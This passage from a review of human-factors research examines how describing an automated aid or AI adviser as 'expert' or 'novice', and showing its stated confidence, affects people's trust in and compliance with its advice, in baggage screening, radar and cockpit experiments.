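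Hou and Jung suggest that the results depend on whom the algorithm is compared with. Among the studies they reviewed, those that found aversion to algorithms often compared the algorithm with a physician, a financial expert or "a very well qualified person". Those that found appreciation, including studies by Logg and colleagues, usually compared it with another participant. People may have followed whichever adviser sounded more competent.

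### Reversing the preference by changing the description

To test this idea, Hou and Jung tried to produce both results with the same task. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online jobs for pay. Participants answered questions with a number from 0 to 100. Some questions were analytical, such as how many of the shapes in a picture were green triangles. Others were creative, such as how many people out of 100 would find one painting more creative than another. After each answer, participants saw an adviser's suggestion and could revise their own.

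The suggestions contained no information about the correct answer. The software took each participant's first answer and added or subtracted a random number between 6 and 9. Hou and Jung then calculated how far participants moved towards the suggestion:

influence = (final answer − first answer)/(suggestion − first answer)

For example, a participant who first answered 40, saw a suggestion of 48 and changed her answer to 44 had moved halfway to the suggestion, an influence of 0.5.

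In Experiment 1, the advisers were an "Artificial Intelligence System" and another Mechanical Turk worker, each described as having scored higher than most participants in a previous experiment. On average, participants moved 57% of the way towards the AI's suggestions and 45% towards the worker's. In Experiment 2, the human advisers were described as a group of experts with years of experience in art education and creativity, and the machine as an algorithm that combined several workers' answers. Changing the descriptions reversed the preference, with participants moving 58% of the way towards the experts' suggestions and 45% towards the algorithm's.

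The experts' art credentials also seem to have increased people's trust in them on questions outside art. In Experiment 2, the gap between the experts and the algorithm was clear on analytical questions, such as counting shapes, but not reliable on creative ones. The difference between the two types of question was not significant in a more robust test, so the credentials may have helped equally on both, but either way people did not limit their trust to the experts' own subject.

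Participants also rated each adviser's competence, which Hou and Jung call "expert power". In both experiments, differences in these ratings statistically accounted for the differences in influence. Hou and Jung conclude that descriptions change perceived competence, which then changes how much people rely on the advice. But participants gave the ratings after accepting or rejecting the suggestions, so some may have inferred that an adviser was competent because they had just followed it.

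Experiment 3 compared six advisers on analytical questions, with each participant receiving advice from one human and one machine.

| Adviser | Description | Influence | Perceived competence (out of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of experts | Had years of experience | 0.69 | 17.2 |
| AI | Scored higher than most previous participants | 0.61 | 16.5 |
| Computer | Picked at random from a previous experiment | 0.56 | 15.4 |
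| Algorithm | Combined several workers' answers | 0.51 | 15.5 |
| Person | Picked at random from a previous experiment | 0.44 | 12.6 |
| Another worker | Scored higher than most previous participants | 0.41 | 14.0 |

Overall, participants showed no reliable preference for machines or humans. But the AI had more influence than the other worker even though their descriptions were the same, which suggests that the names implied different levels of competence. Describing a person and a machine in the same words is therefore not enough to make a comparison neutral.

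Influence also varied more among the human advisers (0.41 to 0.69) than among the machines (0.51 to 0.61). This resembles Madhavan's finding that pedigree affected trust in people more than trust in machines. However, Hou and Jung did not compare an "expert" machine with a "novice" one, and that stronger contrast might have widened the machines' range.

The evidence from Experiment 3 is weaker than it appears in the table. Six advisers make 15 possible pairs, and some pairs will appear to differ by chance. After Hou and Jung corrected for this, only the experts' advantage over the two other human advisers remained significant. They also reported uncorrected comparisons to show that a researcher who tested just two of the advisers could have found aversion, appreciation or no clear difference, depending on the pair.

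Hou and Jung excluded most of their participants in all three experiments, keeping 47 of 120 in the first, 36 of 120 in the second and 129 of 408 in the third. They had set the exclusion rules in advance, after a pilot study in which many people moved the answer slider at random. But the rules also removed anyone who moved their answer away from a suggestion by more than half the distance to it. A participant who strongly distrusted an adviser could have done this on purpose.

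Hou and Jung acknowledge that their descriptions differed in several ways. The experts were a group with professional experience, whereas the worker was an individual with a good score. "Scored higher than most" is also a claim about performance rather than a category label. The experiments show that descriptions can reverse a preference, but not which words caused the reversal.

### When people do not believe the label

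A label can affect trust only if people believe it. In *An Empirical Study Exploring Difference in Trust* (2021), Elson, Derrick and Merino told 48 students that they would work with a human survival expert, but the partner was a chatbot. The students ranked items by their usefulness to someone stranded in a desert or on a reef, saw the partner's ranking and asked the partner questions. To motivate them, the researchers threatened to withhold course credit for poor final rankings, though every student received it.

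Students who believed that their partner was human trusted it more than those who concluded that it was a chatbot. Students cited the partner's expert knowledge as a sign that it was human, and its quick replies and unnatural tone as signs that it was a machine. All the students had received the same label, so the study cannot show how much the label contributed. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because students who already trusted the partner may have found it easier to believe that it was human.

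Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues (2025), in *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers*, found that lay people favoured legal advice from a language model over advice from lawyers. But the model and the lawyers wrote different texts, and participants could tell them apart better than chance. Their preference could therefore reflect the writing as well as beliefs about the source. Dijkstra and colleagues avoided this problem in 1998 by keeping the arguments the same.

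### What a single encounter can measure

Label-only experiments can measure the direction and approximate size of the initial expectancy, and Hou and Jung's influence scores indicate roughly how large it is. The standard way for a participant to minimize her expected error when combining her own estimate with independent advice is to weight each by its precision, which is higher when its errors vary less. If she gives the advice a weight of *w*, she is treating the adviser as *w*/(1 − *w*) times as precise as herself. The experts' influence of 0.69 implies a ratio of about 2.2, the AI's 0.61 about 1.6, and the other worker's 0.41 about 0.7. Participants probably made no such calculation, but the figures show that a short description can make the same suggestion look much more or less reliable.

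The effect on the answers themselves was smaller. Suggestions were on average about 7.5 points from the first answer, so the difference between the experts and the other worker was roughly 2 points on a 100-point scale. A baggage screener must either search a bag or let it through, so giving a detector slightly more weight would change her decision only when she was already close to undecided.

These experiments cannot show whether people's trust is calibrated. Hou and Jung generated every suggestion by randomly changing the participant's answer, so the advisers had no accuracy of their own and no label deserved more trust than another. Dijkstra's system was always wrong, which would be extraordinary for a system in actual use. If a system is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all three cases wrong in about one in 8,000 sets of three. Participants who expected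 an expert system to be right most of the time may have held a reasonable belief about such systems in general. A fairer criticism is that they neglected the attorney's notes, which gave them evidence about the particular advice they received.

A single encounter also cannot show how long the expectancy lasts. Participants who never learn the right answers have no reason to revise it, so a label that seems powerful over three questions might lose its influence within an hour of feedback. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2023), people estimated jail terms in 20 criminal cases with advice from either a more or a less accurate AI model. They trusted the more accurate model significantly more, a difference that a study of one-off advice could not have detected.

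## Experiments in which the label met the system's record

Operators hear what a system is called and also see it succeed and fail on the job. Experimenters can reproduce this by introducing an aid as "expert" or "novice", letting people work with it for a hundred trials or more, and telling them after each trial whether they were right. The label should matter less as evidence accumulates if it only sets people's initial expectations. But if it also changes how they interpret errors, it could keep its influence much longer, or even end up lowering trust in the system.

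### "Expert" and "novice" advisers over 200 bags

Madhavan and Wiegmann's 2007 luggage-screening experiment tests this most directly. It compared human advisers with machines and "experts" with "novices", and it also varied their accuracy, so that each group's adviser was right on either 70% or 90% of the bags. An "expert" machine and a "novice" machine with the same accuracy therefore deserved the same trust.

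Spain, whose dissertation committee included Madhavan, summarises the results for the automated aids. The label significantly affected compliance and reliance when the aid was right 70% of the time. Participants at first complied more with the "expert" aid than with the "novice" aid. The difference faded as they learned how accurate the aid was, and by the end they complied more with the "novice" aid.

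Participants' estimates of reliability followed a similar pattern. They rated the "expert" aid as more reliable than the "novice" when both were right 90% of the time, but as less reliable when both were right 70% of the time. Spain infers that people forgive a novice's errors more readily than an expert's. He also concludes that presenting a system as an expert raises expectations and makes trust harder to calibrate.

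The early preference for the "expert" aid and its gradual disappearance are to be expected if people start from a label and learn from experience. The reversal is harder to explain, because the "expert" label ended up reducing compliance with an aid that was just as good as the other. Not every measure reversed, however. Participants trusted "expert" advisers more than "novice" ones overall, with human and machine advisers and both levels of reliability taken together.

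### Three accounts that seem to disagree

The abstract of Madhavan's dissertation, which includes this experiment as Study 2, compares machines with people rather than experts with novices. Participants depended more on the "novice" machine than on the "novice" person. After the "expert" machine made errors, their compliance with it and reliance on it dropped significantly relative to the "expert" person. They still reported more trust in automation than in people throughout.

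Madhavan's later conference paper, *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, appears to contradict Spain. She writes that people using the "novice" aid in the 2007 experiment were probably more sensitive to its "easy" errors, which are misses of targets that the operator spots easily. She attributes this to low expectations of newly developed technology, and suggests that it may have left trust in the "novice" aid less well calibrated than trust in the "expert".

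| Account | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | "Expert" and "novice" machines, both right 70% of the time | More compliance with the "expert" at first, and with the "novice" by the end |
| Madhavan's dissertation | Machines and people of the same pedigree | More dependence on the "novice" machine than the "novice" person, and less on the "expert" machine than the "expert" person after errors |
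| Madhavan's conference paper | Responses to easy errors by "novice" and "expert" machines | Probably a harsher response to the "novice" |

Taken together, the results in Spain's summary and the dissertation abstract show that the "expert" machine fared worse than both the "novice" machine and the "expert" person. Participants therefore seem to have reacted to the combination of a machine and a claim of expertise, not to either alone. People know that human experts sometimes make mistakes, but they may expect an expert machine to make none.

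Spain's conclusion that people forgave the "novice" is harder to reconcile with Madhavan's that they judged it harshly. The difficulty of the error may matter. Missing an easy target could confirm a screener's suspicion that a new machine is not ready, while she would excuse a miss in a cluttered bag from a beginner but not from an expert. If so, the reactions to difficult errors must have outweighed those to easy ones by the end of the task. Comparing compliance after each kind of error under each label would test this. Until someone does, Spain's account deserves more weight, because Spain reports how compliance changed, whereas Madhavan qualifies her explanation with "likely" and "possibly".

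*Who's the real expert here?* gave participants a human and an automated adviser at the same time. Participants chose a route for a military convoy through an area with roadside bombs and insurgents, and the researchers described the advisers much as Madhavan and Wiegmann had. Participants tended to trust the human adviser more, though not in every condition. This is closer to the dissertation's finding on compliance with experts than to its finding that people always reported more trust in automation. People may compare the advisers more directly when both are present, and choosing the wrong route past roadside bombs is a more frightening mistake than missing a knife in a simulated suitcase.

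### What ordinary learning would predict

Some simple arithmetic shows why the reversal needs explaining. Suppose a screener who hears "expert" expects as much of a detector as if she had already seen it judge 18 bags correctly and 2 wrongly. Her colleague, who hears "novice", expects as much as if he had seen 12 right and 8 wrong. They begin by expecting 90% and 60% accuracy. Each then watches the detector judge 70 bags correctly and 30 wrongly. If they simply add the new cases to the old, their expectancies become

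"expert": (18 + 70)/(20 + 100) = 0.73

"novice": (12 + 70)/(20 + 100) = 0.68

The gap has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 5. More bags would shrink it further but never reverse it, because she approaches 70% from above and he from below.

Now suppose that the screener is so struck by an expert's mistakes that she counts each new one twice. Her expectancy becomes

88/(88 + 2 + 60) = 0.59

She now expects the detector to perform worse than her colleague expects, and worse than it actually performs. If the errors occur at a steady rate, the order reverses after about 30 bags.

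However, counting errors twice gives them too much weight. The table illustrates this with a detector that is right 90% of the time, listing both screeners' expectancies after 100 bags.

| Weight of each new error by the "expert" | "Expert", right 70% | "Novice", right 70% | "Expert", right 90% | "Novice", right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 1.5 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
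| 2 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Madhavan and Wiegmann's participants rated the "novice" aid as more reliable when the aids were 70% reliable, and the "expert" as more reliable when they were 90% reliable. Only the middle row has that pattern. The numbers are invented, and the weight that fits changes with the starting expectancies and the number of bags, so 1.5 is not an estimate. But the table shows that a modest extra weight on an expert's errors is enough to make people rate a poor aid lower when it is labeled "expert", while they still rate a good aid higher with that label.

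Ordinary learning can also produce a reversal if both screeners expect too much at first and one is surer than the other. Suppose the colleague expects the "novice" to be right 80% of the time, as firmly as if he had already seen it get 80 bags right and 20 wrong. After the same 100 bags he will expect (80 + 70)/200, or 75%, which is more than the screener's 73%, though neither has given errors extra weight. It seems unlikely that people would be that much surer about a novice than about an expert, although someone who regards "expert" as sales talk might hold the expectation loosely. Researchers could check by asking participants before the first bag how accurate they expect the aid to be and how sure they are.

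The experiment's results could also be explained by participants changing the category in which they place the machine. A screener who hears that a machine is an expert and then sees it fail on three bags in ten may decide that it is not an expert. She may also decide that whoever described it was careless or dishonest, and discount anything else they told her about it. Poor performance does not contradict a "novice" label in the same way. Her trust should drop suddenly if she rejects the label, but gradually if she instead gives extra weight to each error. Group averages tend to hide this difference, because participants who reject the label at different times will together produce a smooth decline.

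### Dzindolet and colleagues on errors and disuse

People are usually thought to give a machine's errors extra weight because they expect it never to fail, an expectation called the perfect automation schema. This would explain why Dzindolet and colleagues' participants disused automated aids more than human ones despite saying that they preferred the automated aids. On this account, people say they prefer automated aids because they expect machines not to fail, but disuse them after seeing one fail.

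Madhavan cites a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which information about how a system works reduced the damage that errors did to trust, even when the extra trust was unwarranted. For example, a screener who learns that a detector confuses umbrella handles with knives might keep trusting it after it wrongly flags an umbrella. She would be right to do so if the detector is reliable on everything else, but if it is poor at finding weapons of any kind, the explanation gives her a reason to keep following bad advice.

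Pop and colleagues examined expectations and explanations together in *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014). They had 225 participants search 200 X-ray images of luggage for weapons with an aid whose reliability varied. They also measured how trustworthy each person expected automation in general to be. People with high expectations adjusted their trust more, whether reliability rose or fell.

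The schema explains why these participants reacted more strongly to a decline, but not why they also reacted more strongly to an improvement. Someone who remembers errors and overlooks successes should be slow to notice that a machine has improved. These participants seem instead to have watched the machine's performance closely, or to have readily revised their expectations. In the equation for trust given earlier, they had a shorter time constant *τ*.

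The difference between people with high and low expectations disappeared when Pop and colleagues changed what participants believed had caused the errors. They recommend attributing errors to factors outside the automation, since this helps people understand when it is more or less reliable. For a baggage screener, "it fails on densely packed bags" is more useful than "it sometimes fails", because she can make her trust more functionally specific by lowering it only for packed bags.

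Participants came to the study with these expectations, so it does not show what would happen if an experimenter raised them by calling an aid "expert". People who think well of automation may also differ from others in their experience or their interest in the task. Such general attitudes are hard to measure as well. In *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*, Drzakowski (2005) gave 253 students a published questionnaire on their tendency to trust machines, and it was the only scale in her study without acceptable internal consistency.

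### Easy and difficult errors

Spain, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) found that people lost more trust in an automated aid when it failed on tasks that people find easy than when it failed on difficult ones. A screener who sees the outline of a pistol while the display reads "no weapon" can tell for herself that the detector is wrong. She may also conclude that a machine that misses a pistol in plain view could miss any weapon.

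That inference is often wrong, because different things are difficult for machines and people. A detector that matches shapes against a library of known weapons might miss an obvious pistol lying at an unusual angle, yet find a blade that no person would spot in the clutter. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* cites the 2007 experiment as evidence that errors on easy cases reduce trust even in a system that is more accurate overall than a person working alone.

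Operators can also correct a system's errors most readily on easy cases. A screener can use her own judgement on simple bags and follow the detector only on cluttered ones. Its errors on the simple bags then do harm only if they lead her to ignore it on the cluttered bags too.

In an experiment by Maltz and Shinar (2003), an imperfect system that pointed out possible targets helped participants when the images were difficult to read but made them perform worse when the images were easy. Maltz and Shinar thought that on easy images the system only added to participants' workload. Spain proposes instead that participants could see the system's mistakes on those images, lost trust in it and stopped using it. Maltz and Shinar did not measure trust, so their results cannot show which explanation is right. Spain's explanation also does not fully explain the worse performance, since people who ignore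 an aid on images they can read well should do about as well as they would alone.

An aid's errors can be false alarms or misses, and Spain cites evidence from Bliss (2003) that false alarms damage trust more. A label could change how people respond to each kind of error. For example, they might take an "expert" aid's false alarms for caution. Experiments that report only the percentage of correct advice do not show which kind of error reduced participants' trust.

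### Expectations that faded

A label's effect can fade without reversing. Mayer's thesis, *The manipulation of user expectancies* (2008), builds on research in which people's expectations of how well others would perform affected their judgements of how well they did. As Spain describes the experiment, participants who had read that an automated warehouse system was likely to perform well trusted it and depended on it more than those who had read that it was likely to perform badly. The difference in dependence lasted only through the first session, and by the end the two groups depended on the system equally.

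Spain considers this another breakdown of the perfect automation schema. But ordinary learning would lead to equal dependence when two groups start with different expectations and see the same performance. The schema predicts that the group with high expectations will end up depending on the system less than the other group, as happened in Madhavan and Wiegmann's experiment. Mayer's groups may have needed more trials to reach that point. A description of likely performance may also make people expect a good system but not a perfect one, so that its errors surprise them less than those of an "expert".

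The influence of initial attitudes also faded in an experiment with two advisers. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave participants in an X-ray screening task simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Many participants made little use of either. Among those who took advice, people who liked the automation better than the person shifted their reliance towards it during the first half of the task. In the second half, neither relative liking nor relative trust was significantly related to reliance. The study examined attitudes rather than labels, but it is consistent with the idea that people rely on general impressions until they have better information.

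How quickly this happens should depend on how much of the system's work people see. Drzakowski found a hint of this effect. Students in her study had 20 minutes to screen as many bags as they could and could choose to use an "Automatic Weapons Detector". So few chose it that she had the detector run on every bag for the other half of the sample. Trust before the task correlated with trust after it at 0.52 among students who could choose whether to use the detector, and at 0.35 among those for whom it ran on every bag.

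The final opinions of students who saw more of the detector thus depended less on their initial opinions, but the evidence for this is weak. With about 126 students in each half, chance alone would produce a difference this large roughly one time in ten. The initial ratings reflected both the description and a one-minute demonstration. The detector also performed as described, with 85% accuracy for some students and 65% for others, so the study cannot separate the effect of the description from that of the performance.

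Experiments that require participants to look at an aid's advice on every trial, as Madhavan and Wiegmann's did, probably understate how long a label's effects last in workplaces where people can leave a system switched off.

### Descriptions that lasted

In other experiments, what people were told about a system still mattered after they had used it. Merritt and Ilgen's participants read either a favourable or an unfavourable description of a luggage-screening aid, worked with it, and then filled in a trust questionnaire. Spain reports that the machine's perceived characteristics influenced people's trust more than its actual characteristics did, and that trust predicted how often they used it.

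The result shows that an operator's trust can differ a good deal from what a test of the machine would justify. It does not show that the description outweighed the evidence, because someone's perception of a machine at the end of a task already includes the failures she has seen. Perception and trust are also both matters of opinion, so a participant who tends to give generous ratings will give them for both, which makes the two appear more closely linked.

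*Is Ignorance Bliss?* provides clearer evidence, because all participants used the same aid. Madhavan had 40 students look for knives in 400 X-ray images, a fifth of which contained one. Each image appeared for four seconds. The aid then gave its diagnosis, the student answered, and the program revealed whether the answer was right. For every student, the aid was right on 70% of the images in one half of the task and 90% in the other. Half the students heard only that they would have an automated aid. The rest read about its development and functions, and learned that it was new and unproven.

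| | No information | Information, including "new and unproven" |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating | 5.59 | 6.90 |
| Agreement when the aid reported a knife | 55% | 62% |
| Agreement when the aid reported no knife (70% reliable) | 63% | 74% |

Students who knew that the aid was unproven trusted it more than those who knew nothing about it. But when the aid was 90% reliable, the information made no significant difference to how often they agreed with it that a bag contained no knife. Madhavan suggests that good performance made up for the missing information. The information raised average trust by 1.3 points, and the increase from 70% to 90% reliability raised it by slightly less than 1, so the averages do not support her conclusion that the aid's accuracy influenced trust more than information did. The effect on agreement with reports of a knife is less certain than the others. Madhavan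 calls it significant at *p* = .07, although she had set the threshold at .05.

The experiment cannot show what effect the words "new and unproven" had, because the students who read them also read how the aid worked. They therefore had what Lee and See call information about process, which the other students lacked, and this may have increased their trust despite the unflattering label. A third group that read about the aid's functions but not its status would separate the effect of the label from that of the explanation.

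Madhavan describes the informed students' behaviour as more appropriate, but whether it was depends on how often each kind of report from the aid was correct. Suppose that at 70% reliability the aid was right on 70% of the bags with knives and 70% of those without. Among 200 bags, 40 of them with knives, it would report 76 knives and be right about 28, or 37%. It would report no knife for the other 124 bags and be right about 112, or 90%. Under that assumption, the informed students were wise to agree more often when the aid reported no knife, but it is much less clear that they gained by agreeing more often when it reported one.

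Participants in the study by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller had also heard the false alarms for themselves, yet hearsay that understated how often these occurred changed how they acted on that experience. Few people count false alarms exactly, and someone unsure whether a quarter or a half of alarms are false may accept a colleague's lower estimate.

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe and colleagues (2020) introduced the same chatbot to different people with metaphors that implied low or high competence, such as a toddler or an experienced professional. A hidden human operator, who did not know which metaphor the user had seen, wrote the replies. After using the chatbot, people rated it more highly and were more willing to use it again if the metaphor had implied low competence. But people who had not used it were more attracted to versions described as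 highly competent.

This resembles the reversal at 70% reliability, but the chatbot performed as well as a person could, so a bad record cannot explain why people responded less well to the more competent-sounding versions. People seem to have been pleased or disappointed depending on how the chatbot compared with what the metaphor had led them to expect. An "expert" label could therefore worsen people's reactions even to a good system. Madhavan and Wiegmann's participants did not react this way to the aid that was right 90% of the time, but they had feedback on every bag, whereas the quality of a conversation has no agreed score.

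### How much evidence it takes

An operator can discover a large exaggeration much faster than a small one. Suppose a screener expects a detector to be right 90% of the time, but it is right only 70% of the time. If she gets feedback on 20 bags, she will see about 6 errors. A detector that was 90% accurate would make at least 6 errors in only about one in 90 such sets, so she has good reason to revise her opinion within minutes. If she had expected 80% accuracy, 6 errors would give her little reason to do so, because an 80% accurate detector makes at least that many in about one in five sets. Even an attentive user can therefore keep believing a modestly exaggerated label for a long time.

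These figures assume that she learns the truth about every bag. At a real checkpoint, she would learn of false alarms but rarely of misses. Experience could then correct her trust in the detector's flags, while the label could still determine how much she trusts the detector when it flags nothing.

Even plentiful evidence may not remove the label's influence, because an error can have more than one explanation. A screener who sees the detector flag a harmless bag may blame the way someone packed it, the difficulty of the image or the machine itself. Pop and colleagues found that the explanation people choose affects how their trust responds to reliability, and the reversal in Madhavan and Wiegmann's experiment suggests that pedigree can affect which explanation they choose. When the aid was right 90% of the time, participants had few errors to explain and the "expert" kept its advantage.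 At 70%, they had about 60 errors to explain over the whole task, and many seem to have excused a novice's errors as part of learning but decided that an expert should have known better.

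## Experiments that add stated confidence or accuracy to the label

Many detection systems calculate how closely an image matches a target, and designers can show the result as a percentage beside the advice "weapon" or "no weapon". This percentage is the system's stated confidence, its estimate of the probability that its advice on a single case is correct. Designers can also state the system's accuracy, which is an average over many cases. A screener who sees "75%" beside a flagged bag has a reason to search it whether or not her supervisor calls the detector an expert. If she understands and believes the figure, the label should no longer affect her decision.

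### Likelihood alarms and changing confidence

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested an early form of stated confidence, the likelihood alarm, which gives different signals for different probabilities that something is wrong. According to Spain, participants monitored a system for problems while doing a tracking task. Those with the likelihood alarm performed better and divided their attention more appropriately than those with an ordinary on-off alarm. With a likelihood alarm, a busy operator can respond to likely problems at once and leave doubtful ones until she has time.

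Pilots have a similar problem when ice builds up on an aircraft and they must act before it stalls. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle icing. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, which Spain gives as 70%. The other half saw its changing confidence, shown as 89%, 50% or 25%.

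Pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Spain adds that the pilots with the fixed figure tended to follow the aid too often. He also notes that McGuirl and Sarter inferred trust from compliance rather than measuring it directly. Even so, the better estimates of accuracy are evidence of better calibrated expectations.

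Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) note a drawback in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. Many of the pilots reported that they always rejected low-confidence advice, including advice that was correct. Whether this was a mistake depends on what else they knew. If advice is right only a quarter of the time and there is one clear alternative, a pilot with no other evidence will make more correct decisions by rejecting all of it. A pilot can do better only with some way of recognising when the advice is correct.

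Other experiments have found no benefit from graded information. Tatasciore and colleagues describe two by Bartlett and McCarley in which participants judged whether an image contained more blue or orange dots. An aid displayed the strength of its evidence as a rating, as odds such as 39 to 1, or as a percentage, but none of these formats improved how well participants used it. In Colcombe's cockpit experiments, using three-stage alerts instead of two-stage ones did not make up for the harm frequent false alarms did to pilots' other tasks.

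The results may be mixed because a confidence figure helps most when it changes which answer is best. If the figure falls from 89% to 25%, a pilot has reason to do the opposite of what the aid advises, but if it falls from 95% to 65%, he has no such reason unless he has his own evidence against the advice. If the colour the dot aid recommended was always the more likely one, a participant who followed it every time would have gained nothing from knowing the odds.

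### "SUPER CONTRAST DETECTOR" and "CONTRAST DETECTOR"

Spain and Bliss tested whether people would read the same figure differently under another label, which the preceding experiments do not show. They gave their 41 students an aid with one of two names and descriptions. The expert aid, "SUPER CONTRAST DETECTOR", was described as highly advanced, with sophisticated algorithms and superior test scores. The novice aid, "CONTRAST DETECTOR", was described as obsolete, with outdated algorithms and inferior test scores. Both aids gave exactly the same advice.

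Each simulated radar image contained ten objects and appeared for one second. The aid then displayed its confidence that a target was present, as a number on a coloured bar, and the student decided whether there had been one and received feedback. In each session the aid showed 75%, 50% and 25% confidence on 24 images each, and gave no advice on the remaining 24. The percentages were accurate, since targets appeared in 18, 12 and 6 of those images, respectively. Students did one session with clearer images and one with poorer ones.

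Stated confidence had a large effect on how often students reported a target. With clearer images, they reported one on an average of 18.4 of the 24 images when stated confidence was 75%, 12.5 when it was 50% and 8.2 when it was 25%, and the label made no significant difference. With poorer images, the label mattered at some confidence levels.

| Stated confidence | Images with a target, out of 24 | Targets reported, expert aid | Targets reported, novice aid | False-alarm rate, expert aid | False-alarm rate, novice aid |
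|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 18 | 20.34 | 17.82 | 87% | 74% |
| 50% | 12 | 15.74 | 12.81 | 68% | 58% |
| 25% | 6 | 8.95 | 10.09 | Not given | Not given |

The evidence that the label had an effect is strongest at 50%, where Spain and Bliss found significant differences in both the number of targets reported and the false-alarm rate. The evidence is weaker at 75%. They give *p* = .05 for the difference in targets reported, but their test statistic corresponds to about .057, just above the usual threshold. The difference in false alarms was less than one over the six images without a target and was not significant (*p* = .09), although Spain and Bliss discuss it as an effect of the label. At 25%, the label had no reliable effect on either measure.

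One of the false-alarm rates at 50% is probably a misprint. The two groups' rates average 63%, but Spain and Bliss give 58% for all students. A rate of about 48% with the novice aid would match the overall figure and explain why the difference was so clearly significant.

### When following the aid more is not an error

It is tempting to conclude that the expert label made students gullible, because they reported more than 20 targets when there were only 18. But suppose a student can see nothing useful in a poor image and knows only that the aid is 75% confident. She will be right most often if she always answers "present", which gives her 18 correct answers out of 24. If she instead matches the rate, answering "present" on a random three-quarters of the images, her expected score is

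24 × (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) = 15

Psychologists call this second strategy probability matching. It feels reasonable because it produces the right number of targets, but the student cannot tell which images should get her six "absent" answers.

The students got almost no useful evidence from the poor images. With the expert aid, their false-alarm rate was 87% on the six images without a target, or 5.2 false alarms. The other 15.1 of their 20.34 reports were hits, a hit rate of 84%. With the novice aid, both rates were 74%. Counting both hits and correct rejections, the expert group answered about 15.9 images correctly and the novice group about 14.9. The expert label increased compliance and, if anything, slightly increased the number of correct answers.

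Even with clearer images, students would have done better to follow the stated percentage. Judging by their reports and false alarms, they answered about 16.8 of 24 correctly at both 75% and 25%. Always answering "present" at 75% and "absent" at 25% would have given 18 correct each time. The students could tell some images apart by eye, but they overruled the aid more often than that ability justified.

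When half the images contain a target, a student who cannot read them will get about 12 answers right however often she answers "present". The extra reports with the expert aid changed only the kind of error, replacing misses with false alarms. Whether that matters depends on how harmful each error is. If a miss does harm *M* and a false alarm does harm *F*, reporting a target is worthwhile whenever its probability is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). A baggage screener who considers a missed weapon ten times as bad as a needless search should search any bag with more than a one in eleven chance of containing one. A soldier deciding whether to fire at a vehicle that may be friendly needs much stronger evidence. A label that leads people to report more targets could therefore improve the screener's decisions and worsen the soldier's.

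### Belief in the figure and belief in the advice

A label can legitimately affect how people use stated confidence, because a figure is only useful if it is accurate. Someone who believes that "CONTRAST DETECTOR" runs on outdated algorithms has reason to doubt its percentages, and might treat 75% as 62% and 25% as 38%, moving both towards the 50% they would assume without an aid. Someone who trusts the expert aid would use its figures without adjusting them.

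If this is how the label worked, the expert group should have reported more targets than the novice group at 75%, fewer at 25% and the same number at 50%. The results with poor images at 75% and 25% went in those directions, though neither difference was clearly significant. But the most reliable difference was at 50%, where there should have been none. The 50% figure gave students no reason to prefer either answer, but the accompanying message was still that a target could be present. When that suggestion came from an expert, it may have been enough to make students report a target.

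The larger experiment in Spain's dissertation supports this second explanation. Participants with the expert aid were more willing to answer "present" overall, and with clearer images they reported somewhat more targets even when the aid stated only 25% confidence. If they had just trusted the expert aid's figures more, they would have reported fewer targets at that level. The label seems to have shifted participants' response bias toward reporting targets without making them better at interpreting the percentages.

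### The larger experiment

Spain recruited 115 students for the dissertation and analysed data from 106. Eighty worked with an aid and 26 worked alone. The task was nearly the same as before, but participants also rated their trust from 1 to 5 after each piece of advice, and gained or lost a point for each decision.

The descriptions went well beyond the words "expert" and "novice". "SUPER CONTRAST DETECTOR" was described as coming from the nation's top military research firm, having an extensive database of targets and being in use in the Middle East. Its algorithms were "highly effective", and tests had shown that its accuracy set the standard for such systems. "CONTRAST DETECTOR" was described as coming from a small technical college, and the Department of Defense was still considering whether to try it in the field. Its algorithms were "relatively ineffective" and its accuracy was below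 standard. Participants had to answer questions about the description correctly before they could start.

These descriptions, like Merritt and Ilgen's, combine a category with claims about performance. Participants who trusted the expert aid more may have been responding to its label, its maker, its military use or its test results, so neither experiment can isolate the effect of the word "expert".

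Stated confidence affected compliance much more than the label did. Participants reported a target on 36% of images at 25% confidence, 54% at 50% and 75% at 75%, a range of 39 percentage points. The expert and novice aids differed by 6 points (58% against 52%), which was statistically significant, so information about each case reduced the importance of the label without removing it.

The label's effect on trust also lasted.

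| When participants rated their trust | Scale | Expert aid | Novice aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before using the aid | 1 to 7 | 4.82 | 3.64 |
| After each piece of advice (average) | 1 to 5 | 2.92 | 2.50 |
| After each session (average) | 1 to 7 | 3.31 | 2.84 |

All three differences were significant. Spain emphasises that trust in the expert aid stayed higher throughout. Madhavan and Wiegmann's luggage-screening experiment had led him to expect that it would fall faster than trust in the novice aid, but he found no sign of this in the ratings after each piece of advice. The questionnaires suggest that it did fall faster. Between the first questionnaire and the later ones, trust fell by about 1.5 points in the expert aid and 0.8 in the novice aid, so the gap shrank by more than half, as it would with ordinary learning. However, the questions were not identical, and Spain did not test the difference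 between the two declines.

It is less clear why trust did not reverse, as compliance had when Madhavan and Wiegmann's aid was right 70% of the time. Spain suggests that people judge a system less severely when it displays how sure it is. This is plausible because a screener who reads "75%" already knows that one such bag in four is harmless, so a single harmless bag does not prove the figure wrong, as it would the answer "weapon". Testing this explanation would require giving some participants the expert aid without its percentages, which Spain did not do.

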